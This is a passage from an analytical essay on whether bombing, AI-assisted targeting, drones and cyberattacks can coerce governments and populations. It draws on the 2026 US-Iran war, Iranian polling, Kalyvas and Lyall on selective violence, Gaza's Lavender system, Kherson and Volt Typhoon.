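This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The US military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and attacks became much more frequent. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, so the military introduced the software where oversight was already weak. The finding still counts against the claim that better detection alone protects civilians.

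Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which detection by Maven clearly led to harm. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. One survivor, who lost an arm, says that he and his two dead friends were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim.

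### What the attackers wanted

Washington gave several reasons for the war, and they required different things of Iran. The most ambitious was regime change. Trump encouraged Iranians to take over their government, and the first strikes aimed to kill Iran's leaders. But Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the security forces kept working. The leadership also did not split in a way that might have let someone else take power, as Nima Mina notes in *Das iranische Regime hat überlebt, doch wie viel Rückhalt hat es?* (2026), an essay on the Swiss news site Journal21. The result fits Horowitz and Reiter's finding that air attacks are less successful when the attacker demands a change of leaders.

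Trump wanted Iran to accept strict limits on its nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that in June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Weapons usually need about 90 percent, but enriching to 60 percent is most of the work of reaching that level. The agreement of June 2026 called for Iran to dilute this stockpile, which would increase the time Iran would need to build a bomb. It left the future of the nuclear programme to further talks, which have produced nothing.

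The third aim, punishment, has continued since the heavy bombing ended, through a naval blockade of Iran's ports. American officials say the blockade will soon force Iran to make concessions. In *Iran Update, August 27, 2026*, for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, Glynn (2026) found that Iranian officials still opposed concessions despite economic pressure and a worsening fuel crisis. In December a foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, said the blockade would "only make us more determined". A spokesman would say this whether or not it was true, but the government's actions haven't yet contradicted him.

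### An agreement that didn't hold

The heaviest bombing ended in early April, after 39 days. Fighting has stopped and started since then, as Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) explains, and no pause has led to a lasting settlement.

The two sides came closest to a settlement in June. *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) described a preliminary deal to end the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Trump signed it on 17 June. In return for Iran's promise to dilute its uranium, the United States waived sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely at once, which AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) calls a "major concession from Washington". The two governments gave themselves 60 days to agree on the rest.

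Within ten days the United States and Iran were attacking each other again. Washington accused Iran of attacking a cargo ship in the strait and struck Iran, and Iran hit American sites in the Gulf. An American official soon announced that both sides would stop and meet for talks, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. By mid-July the United States had resumed its blockade, according to Hilotin's *US blockade of Iran* (2026). The 60 days ran out on 17 August. That day Trump said Iran "should put up the white flag of surrender", while a senior Iranian official announced a "fully offensive" policy, according to MarineLink's *Iran Shifts to the Offensive as US Diplomacy Stalls* (2026).

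In November the American command for the Middle East created a task force to stop weapons and sanctioned goods crossing Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea, while Qatar tried to mediate (Ben Ari, 2026, *Breakthrough ahead?*). *Fighting With Iran Appears to Escalate Despite U.S. Claims of Calm* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that American forces may have suffered more damage around the strait than Washington has disclosed. By 7 December the talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far fewer than in March (ABC News, 2026, *Iran live updates*).

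Iran promised to dilute its uranium while it still had forces to fight with, which looks like a small success for coercion. But the United States granted sanctions relief in return, so the promise was closer to a trade than a surrender.

Distrust makes a bigger deal difficult. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said in December that whenever Iran had negotiated with the Americans, they had started a war or broken an agreement. He has an interest in blaming Washington, and the Americans accuse Iran of breaking the June deal first. But Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran in June 2025, while nuclear talks were under way, so Iran's leaders have good reason to distrust American promises to stop attacking.

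### What Iranians told pollsters

GAMAAN, a polling foundation based in the Netherlands, surveyed Iranians online from 20 to 27 June, just after the agreement. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) reports the answers of 31,450 people inside Iran, weighted to match the literate population aged 15 and over.

Respondents were divided over the bombing, with 42 percent calling it military aggression against Iran and nearly as many disagreeing. About 60 percent were satisfied that the war had weakened the Islamic Republic. Fifty-two percent said Khamenei's killing had not saddened them, while 24 percent said it had.

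GAMAAN also asked whether people had supported foreign military intervention to change Iran, both before and after the 39 days. Thirty-eight percent said they had supported it at both times, and 27 percent said they had opposed it at both. Eight percent had turned against it and 4 percent had come to support it. Support therefore fell from about 46 to 42 percent, a small change after weeks of bombing. But people were recalling their earlier opinions, which they tend to remember as closer to their present ones than they were.

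Few of these answers suggest that the country had rallied behind its rulers, but they don't show a wish to accept American terms either. About 68 percent thought the June agreement did not serve the Iranian people. That included 81 percent of those who want regime change and 62 percent of "principlists", who are loyal to the Supreme Leader and the ideals of the 1979 revolution. The first group probably feared that the deal had rescued the regime and the second that it gave too much away, so a government that wanted to follow public opinion would have had no clear course to take.

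Much of the hostility to the regime also predated the war. In January 2026 the authorities killed protesters on a scale that human rights organisations called unprecedented, and 80 percent of GAMAAN's respondents thought this response was wrong. In June, 47 percent saw regime change as a precondition for any improvement, up five points from a year earlier. The killings and the bombing both happened during that year, so the survey can't separate their effects.

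### The case for a rally

Narges Bajoghli and Vali Nasr, two scholars of Iran, argue instead in *Iran's Theory of Victory* (Foreign Affairs, October 2026) that a considerable part of the population rallied around the flag. In their view, anger at the United States pushed domestic quarrels aside, made another uprising less likely, and left many people willing to accept hardship to defend the country. They rely mainly on conversations with Iranians of differing politics. One was a former political prisoner who felt let down by American promises. Another, a writer and artist, rejected the Islamic Republic but did not think foreign powers should decide Iran's future.

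Mina objects that Bajoghli and Nasr don't state how many people they spoke to or how they chose them, so nobody can tell how common these views are. It is also unclear whether they tracked opinions over time, which they would need to do to show a rally. This criticism is sound, but it doesn't undermine their most interesting point, that patriotism is not the same as support for the regime. Someone can want the government gone and still refuse to help a foreign power remove it, and bombing is likely to strengthen that refusal.

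Later figures make a lasting rise in support for the government look unlikely. Gallup's first survey of Iran since the war began found approval of the leadership at a record low (Vigers, *Iran's Public Mood Darkens Amid War and Unrest*, 2026). Approval was 34 percent, 13 points below the previous reading (International Business Times, *Iranians' Opinion of Their Leaders is Souring as the War Drags on*, 2026). Seventy-two percent said their local economy was getting worse, up from 46 percent in 2024. The share whose ratings of their present and future lives count as "suffering" rose from 15 to 34 percent.

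A short rally in March could have started and ended between Gallup's two surveys. The period between them also includes the 2025 war, the January killings and a long economic decline, so bombing can't explain all of the fall in approval. Low approval is evidence about morale rather than resolve.

### Why online and telephone polls disagree

The best evidence for a rally in Iran comes from a telephone poll about the earlier war, in which Israel and the United States bombed Iran for twelve days. *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, covers interviews from September and October 2025, a few months after the bombing. Respondents gave "very positive appraisals" of parts of the government's and the military's performance, but also expressed political and economic discontent. Nine in ten people rated Iran's missile attacks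 on Israel a success, according to Mina. In a GAMAAN survey that September, 63 percent of respondents saw the war as a conflict between Israel and the Islamic Republic rather than between Israel and the Iranian people.

Fear explains part of the difference. People who answer the phone can't be sure who is calling, and they know the caller has their number. Even in GAMAAN's anonymous survey, a quarter of respondents declined to say whether they had joined the January protests. Cautious people may praise the army on the phone or refuse to take part, and either response makes the country look more loyal than it is.

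Online polls have the opposite problem. GAMAAN distributes its questionnaire through VPNs, programs that bypass state internet censorship. Its researchers wrote in ThePrint that about 90 percent of Iranian internet users relied on VPNs by 2025, so the method reaches far beyond committed dissidents. But those who choose to answer may be unusually interested in politics. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, adds that they may be younger, more educated and more urban than the population.

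Weighting can correct some of this. If graduates make up half of the respondents but only a quarter of the population, the pollster counts each graduate's answer as half an answer. This corrects the share of graduates, but it doesn't help if graduates who hate the government are more likely to click on the link than graduates who support it, because the pollster can't look up how many of each there are in the population.

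GAMAAN weights some answers much more heavily than others, so its 31,450 answers carry only as much information as about 6,211 equally weighted ones. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points. GAMAAN reports a more cautious 3 points, but neither margin accounts for bias from people choosing whether to take part.

The two polls also asked about different things. Someone can be glad that missiles hit Israel and still want the regime to fall, so the results are less contradictory than they look. Support for the government probably lies between the two results, though nobody can currently say where.

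### Why nobody rose up

The protests in January showed that huge numbers of Iranians would take to the streets. If a quarter of literate people over 14 took part, as GAMAAN estimates, that was about 14 million. The bombing that followed killed the head of the regime they had protested against, yet no nationwide uprising came.

People may have stayed at home because they supported the government against a foreign enemy, but there are simpler explanations. Mina points out that people under bombardment look for shelter and take care of their relatives. Iranians had also just seen what happened to protesters. The state shut down the internet during the war, which made it harder to organise and cost many people their income. Above all, the security forces stayed loyal. On 18 September the Basij, the regime's volunteer militia, marched through Tehran with rifles in a patriotic rally. Al-Monitor's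 *As Iran regime marks 200 days of war* (2026) interprets the rally partly as a show of force aimed at Iranians.

An absence of street protests could reflect loyalty, fear or exhaustion. The same was true in Germany in 1944, though far more Iranians had openly defied their rulers shortly before the bombing. If GAMAAN's polling is even roughly right, Iran fits Douhet's theory poorly, because the population was already hostile to its government and bombing still didn't turn that hostility into pressure.

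### Iran's pressure on Americans

Iran could punish the United States in return. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Because oil trades on a world market, closing the strait raised fuel prices for Americans too, even though their country produces more oil than it uses. Voters notice petrol prices, and the United States had congressional elections in November.

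Cassier reports a poll showing that Americans were split along party lines nearly three months into the war, though more than a quarter of Republicans did not support it. Trump had strong reasons to want cheaper oil, and prices fell sharply when Hafezi and colleagues reported the June deal. The sanctions waiver was also likely to put more Iranian oil on the market.

Iranian commanders seem to have thought that Americans could be worn down further. On 5 September the Revolutionary Guards tried to attack American naval forces, probably to weaken Washington's resolve to keep up the blockade, according to *Iran Update, September 7, 2026* (Glynn, 2026). Instead, the United States widened the blockade two months later, and in early December Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Expensive fuel may have helped bring about the June bargain, but it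 has not made Washington give up its demands.

### Was the campaign a failure?

Arquilla concludes that strategic air power, even with AI, "failed yet again", as he says it did in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. Some of his history is too harsh on air power. He thinks bombing Iraq in 1991 did little to help the ground forces, whereas Pape credits air strikes with causing mass desertion from the Iraqi army. But most of his argument is compatible with Pape's. He notes that the Taliban fell in 2001 only after American aircraft switched to supporting friendly Afghan fighters, and he expects AI to be most useful in the same kind of work, such as guiding drones on the battlefield.

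He is less convincing when he blames AI for the result. Haste and old data may well explain Minab, but not why Iran's leaders refused to surrender. Perfect targeting would have left them with the same demands and the same reasons for distrust.

The best case for the campaign starts with what it achieved by brute force. The United States and Israel killed much of Iran's leadership in a day and badly weakened its armed forces, without needing to change anyone's mind in Tehran. Iran then promised to dilute its most dangerous uranium. Its government is now less popular than at any time in Gallup's records. A supporter of the war could add that coercion takes time, and that an exhausted Iran may still accept terms it rejected in August.

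The strikes hit more than 13,000 targets but didn't remove Iran's main source of leverage, its ability to threaten shipping in the Gulf. Between 4 and 6 December, British maritime monitors recorded six incidents involving tankers in the region and classified five of them as attacks, according to ABC News. As long as Iran's leaders can make the war expensive for others, they can reasonably believe that holding out will get them better terms.

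The blockade is also putting more pressure on ordinary Iranians than the bombing is. In December the government closed its offices for a day because it was short of heating gas, and a typical monthly wage covered only a quarter of basic needs, International Business Times reports. If Tehran does eventually concede, the interception of tankers will have contributed more than Maven.

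## Can AI make the threat personal enough to work?

In 2026, an ordinary resident of Kyiv or Tehran could do nothing to change the odds of a missile hitting her home, whether she supported her government or not. Schelling thought coercion needed to give its target a way to avoid harm, and bombing at best gives governments that choice. The strongest theoretical case for AI-enabled coercion is that it could give individuals the same choice. An attacker that knew who was helping the enemy, and could strike only those people, would give everyone else a reason to stay out of the war.

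Such a threat would also skip the hardest step in the causal chain, because it doesn't require citizens to unite against their government. Someone who fears a personal threat only has to stop doing something, such as working in an arms factory, and can do that alone.

### Why obedience has to bring safety

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Stathis Kalyvas (2006) studies how armies and rebels control civilians. He distinguishes selective violence, which targets individuals for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which punishes people for where they live or whom they know. Selective violence deters because people can expect to be safe if they don't do what is forbidden.

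Indiscriminate violence can make obeying more dangerous than resisting. Kalyvas cites the sociologist Jan Gross on German-occupied Poland, where members of the resistance often had better identity papers than others, ready answers for the police, and friends who could bribe an official. Many people outside the resistance assumed that the Germans would release them once their innocence became clear, and some died because of that mistake.

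Some invented numbers show why the amount of killing matters less than who runs the risk.

| What the attacker does | Yearly risk of death for people who help the fighters | Yearly risk for people who stay out | Safety gained by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs the whole district | 5% | 5% | none |
| Bombs the district, but the fighters shelter their helpers | 3% | 5% | −2 points |
| Kills only people who help | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points |
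| Aims at people who help, but often kills those nearby | 5% | 3% | 2 points |

Doubling the bombing in the first row would double everyone's risk and still give nobody a reason to obey. An attacker who can tell people apart gets much more obedience with less killing.

Kalyvas calls the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires a conjecture, because researchers can rarely compare places that suffered it with similar places that did not. He also quotes a Vietcong official who thought the movement was weakest in the villages that the government shelled most often.

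### Information usually comes from neighbours

Selective violence requires knowing who did what, and armies usually learn this from local people. Kalyvas thinks most useful information comes from denunciation, in which civilians volunteer what they know about each other. He cites an estimate that informers inside the Irish Republican Army supplied over two-thirds of the authorities' intelligence on it, despite the electronic equipment available.

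People denounce their neighbours only if they expect to survive it. The victim's family may denounce the informer to the other side, and an army can protect informers only where it has some control. Kalyvas therefore expects selective violence to be most common where one side is dominant but its rival still has some presence. Where the two sides are equally strong, informers keep quiet. A British officer in Malaya described a set of vicious circles in which the army needed information to defeat the guerrillas but had to defeat them before anyone would talk.

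AI might break the circle. Software that combines intercepted communications, images and official records could point to people who help the enemy, with no need for informers or a garrison to protect them. It could also help write to each person in his own language, telling him what to stop doing. Kalyvas thought that photographs and captured documents were hard to interpret and of little use in contested areas, but he was writing before smartphones and modern AI, so this may be out of date.

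Better data would solve only part of the problem, because people must also believe that the attacker chooses its victims for what they have done. Kalyvas argues that an army can make some mistakes and still seem selective if it has visible local agents, avoids blatant errors and keeps its informers secret. A distant attacker has no agents in the village. Its data may show that two men met without showing why, so it can punish a fighter's doctor or cousin. If it kills a man who had done nothing, his relatives will tell everyone that obeying didn't save him.

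The attacker could also benefit if people believe that a machine sees everything, because they may obey even when its output is a guess. But people have to keep believing this after the machine makes mistakes, and the attacker may lose human sources in the meantime. Summers (2026) points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that even a lawful strike can make an army lose the cooperation of a community that supplies its intelligence.

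### Shelling worked in Chechnya and bombing backfired in Afghanistan

Armies tend to shell the places where rebels are most active, which makes the effects of shelling hard to measure. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, avoided this problem by studying Russian artillery fire in Chechnya from 2000 to 2005, much of which was close to random. The gunners at one base, Shali, followed a doctrine of firing at irregular times to make movement dangerous for rebels. At the other, Khankala, most of the shelling of settlements was due to drunkenness or accidents.

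Shelling had hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range at least once. Lyall paired each of 159 strikes with a similar settlement that had not been hit, matching them on features such as population, poverty, altitude and recent rebel activity. He counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 attacks to 1.50 in the shelled villages, but only from 2.15 to 2.05 in the comparison villages. The shelling therefore seems to have prevented about half an attack per strike, or 24 percent of the earlier rate.

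This seriously challenges the idea that violence has to be selective to work. Lyall suggests that shelling can empty villages and cut off rebels' supplies, or lead villagers to blame the rebels and press them to stop. The second mechanism is Douhet's theory on a tiny scale. But Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in Chechnya, and the villagers had no government of their own to protect them. Ninety days is also a short time to look for revenge, although Lyall argues that Chechen custom demanded a quick response. And a village from which rebels launch fewer attacks may not have accepted Russian rule.

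His later study of Afghanistan, *Bombing to Lose?*, found instead that insurgents attacked more often near bombed places for at least 90 days afterward. He used declassified US Air Force records of nearly 23,000 air strikes and low passes meant to frighten insurgents between 2006 and 2011, and compared bombed places with similar places that aircraft had left alone. Civilian deaths explained little of the increase, and Lyall thinks the insurgents were protecting their reputation as fighters.

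Aimed American bombs increased insurgent attacks, while random Russian shelling reduced them. A theory based only on how carefully an army picks its targets would predict the reverse. Russia's much greater control of the ground is a plausible explanation, but the two wars differed in too many ways to be sure. Both studies also count what insurgents did, which is only indirect evidence of whether civilians obeyed.

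### Can drones make a threat last?

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that armed drones will make threats more believable. Theorists have long assumed that a threat is most convincing when it costs something to make, as sending ground troops does. Drones are cheap and risk no pilots, so using them might look like a sign of weak commitment. Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* sets out three advantages that Zegart thinks this reasoning misses:

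- **Endurance.** A state can keep drones flying through a long war, so its promise to stay the course is easier to believe.
- **Certainty of precise punishment.** People who expect a strike to find them may behave differently from people who can hope that it will miss.
- **Relative cost.** Drones can impose heavy costs on the target at almost no cost to the attacker.

Between 2015 and 2017, Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers studying at the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States. Their answers suggested that costly threats are less credible than theorists had assumed. The survey is useful evidence of what experienced officers believe, but they weren't under threat when they answered, so it can't show how a government would act under such a threat, still less how a frightened factory worker would. The officers' governments had also chosen them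 to study in America, so they may not be typical of the commanders America would want to coerce.

The argument applies to advanced drones that were still in development, used by states that have them against states that don't. It also doesn't solve Pauly's assurance dilemma. An attacker that can keep drones overhead for years can easily convince people that the danger will last, but may struggle to convince them that it will end if they obey.

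Israel personally threatened Iranian officers during the war of June 2025. According to a recorded phone call published by the Washington Post, an Israeli operative gave an Iranian general twelve hours to escape with his wife and child. Israeli intelligence reportedly contacted more than twenty senior figures in similar ways. They had good reason to believe the threats, because Israel had just killed several of their colleagues at home. Some may have hidden, but the Iranian armed forces kept firing missiles at Israel until the ceasefire.

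### Gaza and the errors that feel random

Israel's war against Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, is the largest known use of software to pick out individuals as targets. In *‘Lavender’*, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described the system of that name, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was male. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home.

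A third system, Habsora, proposed buildings as targets. The Conversation quotes a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) says it could produce 100 targets in less than two weeks, while another article in The Conversation and Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, put the figure at 100 a day. Either rate is far higher than the 50 targets a year that people had produced before.

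The officers told Abraham that in the early weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The Israeli military disputes much of this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack, and says analysts verify each target.

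According to the officers, a sample check found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time. Dawn reports that it wrongly put about 3,700 people on the list, including journalists, human rights activists and displaced people. That figure is 10 percent of 37,000, so it holds only if the whole list was as accurate as the sample. The check also measured whether a man belonged to a militant group, not what he had recently done. A man who quietly stopped fighting had no obvious way to get his name removed.

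The accuracy of the target list matters less because strikes on homes also kill people who aren't on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army bombs ten homes, nine of its ten targets are fighters, and each strike also kills five relatives or neighbours who are not. Of the sixty dead, 85 percent would not have been fighters. Even with a perfect list, the share would be 83 percent, so to people living nearby the killing would look very much like ordinary bombing.

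Gaza is a poor test of a purely personal threat. Israel mainly wanted to destroy Hamas and recover its hostages, and it killed suspected militants more to get rid of them than to change their minds. It gave civilians one general instruction, to leave the areas it was about to attack. Hundreds of thousands moved south, where Israeli strikes killed many of them.

Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths, including fighters, or about 3 percent of the population. That is high civilian vulnerability on Pape's scale. In polls by the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research, the share of Gazans who thought Hamas's decision to attack on 7 October 2023 was right fell from 71 percent in March 2024 to 37 percent in May 2025. But 64 percent still opposed disarming Hamas to end the war. Thousands of people marched against Hamas in March 2025. Hamas's men beat and killed some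 of the critics, and the protests faded within weeks.

Hamas fought for two years before accepting a ceasefire in October 2025 and exchanging its remaining hostages for Palestinian prisoners. It made its biggest concession the following July, when it agreed to disarm. In return, it wanted Israel to end hostilities and withdraw, according to Associated Press' *Hamas reached an agreement to disarm, officials say* (2026). Hamas would store its weapons in Gaza under a Palestinian committee and give none to Israel. An official of the Board of Peace, the body Trump set up to oversee the ceasefire, thought surrendering the heavy weapons and tunnels could take 200 to 350 days.

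Hamas had not disarmed by the end of November. It repeated its promise to disarm on the 30th, according to *Hamas Says It’s Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal* (DeCamp, 2026), an article on the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com. Israel had agreed to let in an international force but reportedly still refused to admit the committee that was supposed to receive the weapons, and its strikes continued.

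If Hamas does disarm, it will have given up something central to its identity while it still had fighters, which would count as successful coercion. But by July Israel held about 60 percent of Gaza and had killed most of Hamas's leaders, and Hamas's allies in Lebanon and Iran were much weaker. Those military losses are enough to explain why Hamas agreed to disarm. No public evidence shows that ordinary Gazans made it agree because they feared for themselves as individuals.

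### Kherson and the people who leave

The attacks on the Ukrainian city of Kherson are often precise without being selective. Russian forces hold the opposite bank of the Dnipro and send small drones across it every day. In 2025 the United Nations commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that drone attacks on civilians along the river amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer. Russian crews watched live video as they chased pedestrians, cars and ambulances, so they could see whom they were about to hit.

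People flew most of these drones manually. AI could let a crew control more drones at once, or help a drone stay on target when jamming cuts the video link, but the attacks didn't depend on AI. The operators also didn't need to know who anyone was, because they attacked people for being outdoors. The only Russian instruction a resident could have obeyed was to leave.

*Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026) puts the region's remaining population at 140,000 and cites the governor's figure of up to 6,500 drone strikes a week. Local officials told ABC News that Russian attacks killed or injured around 20 people a day in September (*'The basement saved me'*, 2026). If the population and casualty figures cover the same area and that rate lasted a year, about one resident in twenty would be killed or injured.

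ForUA's *У Херсоні залишаються близько 65 тисяч людей* (2026) gives an estimate by the head of the city's administration that about 65,000 people remain in Kherson, down from almost 300,000 before the invasion. Drones explain only part of that fall, because Ukrainian officials put the population at roughly 70,000 to 80,000 when their army retook the city in November 2022, well before the drone campaign became systematic. Some people have returned since then while others have fled, so the net change is smaller than the number who left.

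During a local truce at the end of October, Ukrainian forces evacuated 167 residents from the riverside, including 22 children, according to Hyatt's *Ukrainian forces evacuate civilians around Kherson Oblast during Oleshky ceasefire* (2026). Others refused to go because they feared they had nowhere else to live, according to PBS News' *A brief ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine opens a perilous escape window* (2026). Ukrainian officials told Euronews that Russia resumed its attacks when the truce ended. The people who stay have adapted, and anti-drone nets now hang over many streets.

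The drones are helping Russia if it wants to empty the riverbank, but driving people away is a poor way to make Ukraine give in. Those who leave no longer feel the threat, and they take their anger to other towns instead of pressuring the mayor or Kyiv. A more selective threat would have the same problem. An engineer who learned that a foreign army had singled him out could obey by leaving his job, but he could also move, hide, or ask his government for protection.

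### Obeying is not conceding

The targeted country's government can also threaten its own citizens. Kalyvas's theory is about places where rival armed groups compete for control, but a country that is still fighting normally has police in every town. Iran has executed people it convicted of spying for Israel, and Ukrainian courts jail people for collaborating with Russia. Someone who gives in to the threat of a foreign drone may therefore face punishment from their own government, whose police are nearby.

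Even when selective violence works, it may only make people obey. During the Vietnam War, South Vietnam and its American allies forced many peasants into camps. According to research that Kalyvas summarises, this turned many of them into Vietcong sympathisers, yet most cooperated with the authorities who controlled the camps. An army that wants to govern a place might be satisfied with that, and AI could make this control easier. But the army would first have to occupy the place or find some other way to watch and punish people there.

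A country at war can also survive a lot of individual disobedience. The danger of being sent to the front is as personal as any threat could be, and Ukraine's many draft evaders have made it harder for the government to find soldiers. Kyiv still hasn't accepted Russia's terms. If an attacker could frighten away enough recruits, arms workers or drone pilots, it might make the war unwinnable for the target. That would be denial, and it would depend on whether the target could replace the people it lost.

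The United States came close to a selective campaign in the Phoenix programme, which tried to kill, jail or win over members of the Vietcong's organisation one by one. The programme had identified 75 percent of the key people by 1971, according to a CIA officer quoted by Kalyvas. But it could not reach Hanoi's leaders, who kept fighting and conquered the South with a conventional army in 1975.

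## Can AI-enabled cyberattacks cause the panic that bombs did not?

A country can break into a distant enemy's computers even if it can't occupy its territory. Hackers working for the Chinese state have entered American infrastructure networks, and US officials have warned that China could use this access in a war to frighten the public and weaken its will to fight. Douhet expected bombers to have much the same effect. AI now lets attackers break into more systems at lower cost, so his prediction is worth testing again.

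### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that the company exposed in 2023. The group specialises in pre-positioning, or gaining hidden access to a rival's infrastructure networks in peacetime for possible use in war. American agencies found it in communications, energy, transport and water systems, including some in Guam. In February 2024 they said with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt those services, according to *Volt Typhoon* (Uren, 2024).

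Some of the targets hold few secrets, such as the water utility of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts. In late 2023, federal agents told the utility that Chinese hackers had been in its control network for years (Noyes 2026, "Total Defense for an Era of Total War," *Foreign Affairs*).

The clearest official account of China's purpose is the *Opening Statement by CISA Director Jen Easterly*, delivered to a House committee on 31 January 2024. Easterly, then head of the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, said that Chinese hackers were preparing to disrupt pipelines, pollute water and cut phone lines to "incite chaos and panic" and weaken America's ability to marshal "citizen will".

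Easterly also told the committee that causing panic in an enemy society was Chinese military doctrine, and that China had seen a preview of such panic in the Colonial Pipeline attack, Fox News reported. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial's computers, and the company shut down its pipeline, which carries almost half of the East Coast's fuel. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. The authorities warned people not to carry petrol in plastic bags. The panic buying faded soon after the pipeline reopened.

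In 2024, US intelligence agencies wrote that if Beijing thought a major war with the United States was imminent, it "would consider" cyberattacks on American infrastructure, partly to cause "societal panic". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) changed "would" to "could" but still listed panic as an aim.

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China the most active cyber threat and accuses it of pre-positioning. If the United States fought for Taiwan, the agencies expect that Chinese cyberattacks would cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. Their assessment mentions neither panic nor Volt Typhoon.

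The agencies may have become less worried, though there are other explanations. They wrote mainly about the coming year and did not think China planned to invade Taiwan in 2027, so they had less reason to describe a wartime attack. They also published the document two months before President Trump visited Beijing. BISI, a London research institute, treats the omission as a serious gap (*2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*), and Montgomery and Yang (*What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, 2026) accuse the agencies of hedging about ongoing operations. In May, Vish (*Cyber Redlines and China*, 2026) still described Volt Typhoon as present in power grids and water plants.

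### Delay or panic?

Hackers who control a port's computers could hold up ships carrying ammunition to the Pacific. That would be denial, because it would reduce America's chance of defending Taiwan. They could also shut down services that matter mostly to civilians and hope that voters demand peace, which would be punishment.

Lonergan and Poznansky (2025), in *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, think the United States could do little to stop China from attacking military targets once China had decided to fight over Taiwan and expected the United States to join. China might be more hesitant to attack civilian services, because such attacks could unite Americans behind the war or invite similar attacks on Chinese networks.

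China may only need to delay American forces. Michael Mazarr, a deterrence expert at RAND, told Uren that the United States must keep China from believing it has "some sort of magical off switch" that could hold those forces back for several weeks. If Taiwan fell in that time, Washington would have to decide whether to start a much harder war to retake it. Such a plan would depend very little on American morale, but it would benefit from access to computer networks in Guam, which hosts major US bases.

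### Rovner's comparison with the bombers

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once?* (2024), Joshua Rovner, a political scientist at American University, examines the case for causing panic. He begins with Chinese military doctrine, which stresses seizing control of information early in a war. Attacks on American military networks would suit that doctrine, and hackers could carry them out from a safe distance.

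Such attacks would also be difficult. Hackers stay hidden most easily in small operations, but causing serious damage takes a large organisation to gather intelligence, choose targets and write software. Military networks are closed and well guarded, and their defenders would be most alert when war seemed near. Rovner suspects that Chinese planners have therefore turned to civilian infrastructure, which spans a continent and often runs on machinery older than the internet.

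Rovner compares this change to the American bombing of Germany. US airmen planned precise attacks on a few vital industries, but after missing many targets and losing many aircraft, they also sent huge fleets to bomb large industrial areas. He thinks China may also be moving from the targets that matter most to the ones it can hit.

He presents this as a conjecture about motives. The American airmen also changed their methods after a damaging failure, whereas China hasn't yet fought the war in question.

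Rovner's case against the strategy doesn't need the comparison. To make Americans abandon a war in Asia, he argues, cyberattacks on infrastructure would have to meet several conditions that planners may be taking for granted:

- The damage would have to be as bad as officials fear, although hackers often can't predict what an attack will do.
- The services would have to stay down despite the efforts of companies and the government to restore them.
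- The disruption would have to affect opinion more than the deaths of American troops in the war itself.
- People would have to respond by wanting a settlement, when they might want revenge.

Officials could reply that Americans have less at stake in Taiwan than Ukrainians have in Ukraine, and Pape accepts that punishment can work in such cases. Suppose, using invented numbers in his formula, that Taiwan is worth 40 to the United States, compared with the 100 used earlier for a country defending its own land. If the chance of success is 0.6, the cost of fighting is 20 and the chance of bearing that cost is 0.8, then R, the value of resisting, is 24 − 16 = 8. Cyberattacks that raise the cost to 35 lower R to −4, and the United States gives in. But if the attacks also anger Americans enough to raise the value of beating China to 60, R returns to 8.

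Japan made a similar bet in 1941. Its leaders hoped that a crippling first blow and a bloody defence of their conquests would make Americans settle rather than fight for distant territories. Instead, the attack on Pearl Harbor ended the American debate about entering the war. The comparison is imperfect because that attack killed about 2,400 people, while a cyberattack might kill nobody.

### Why hackers make poor coercers

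Gomez (2018) explains in *Coercion and Cyberspace* that the usual conditions for coercion, such as a clear demand and a believable promise to stop, are hard to meet in cyberspace.

Threatening a specific cyberattack can make it impossible. A general can parade missiles without making them useless, but if a hacker reveals which weakness he plans to use, the victim can fix it. Mazarr calls this a "constant dilemma". The threat therefore has to stay vague, which makes it easier to doubt.

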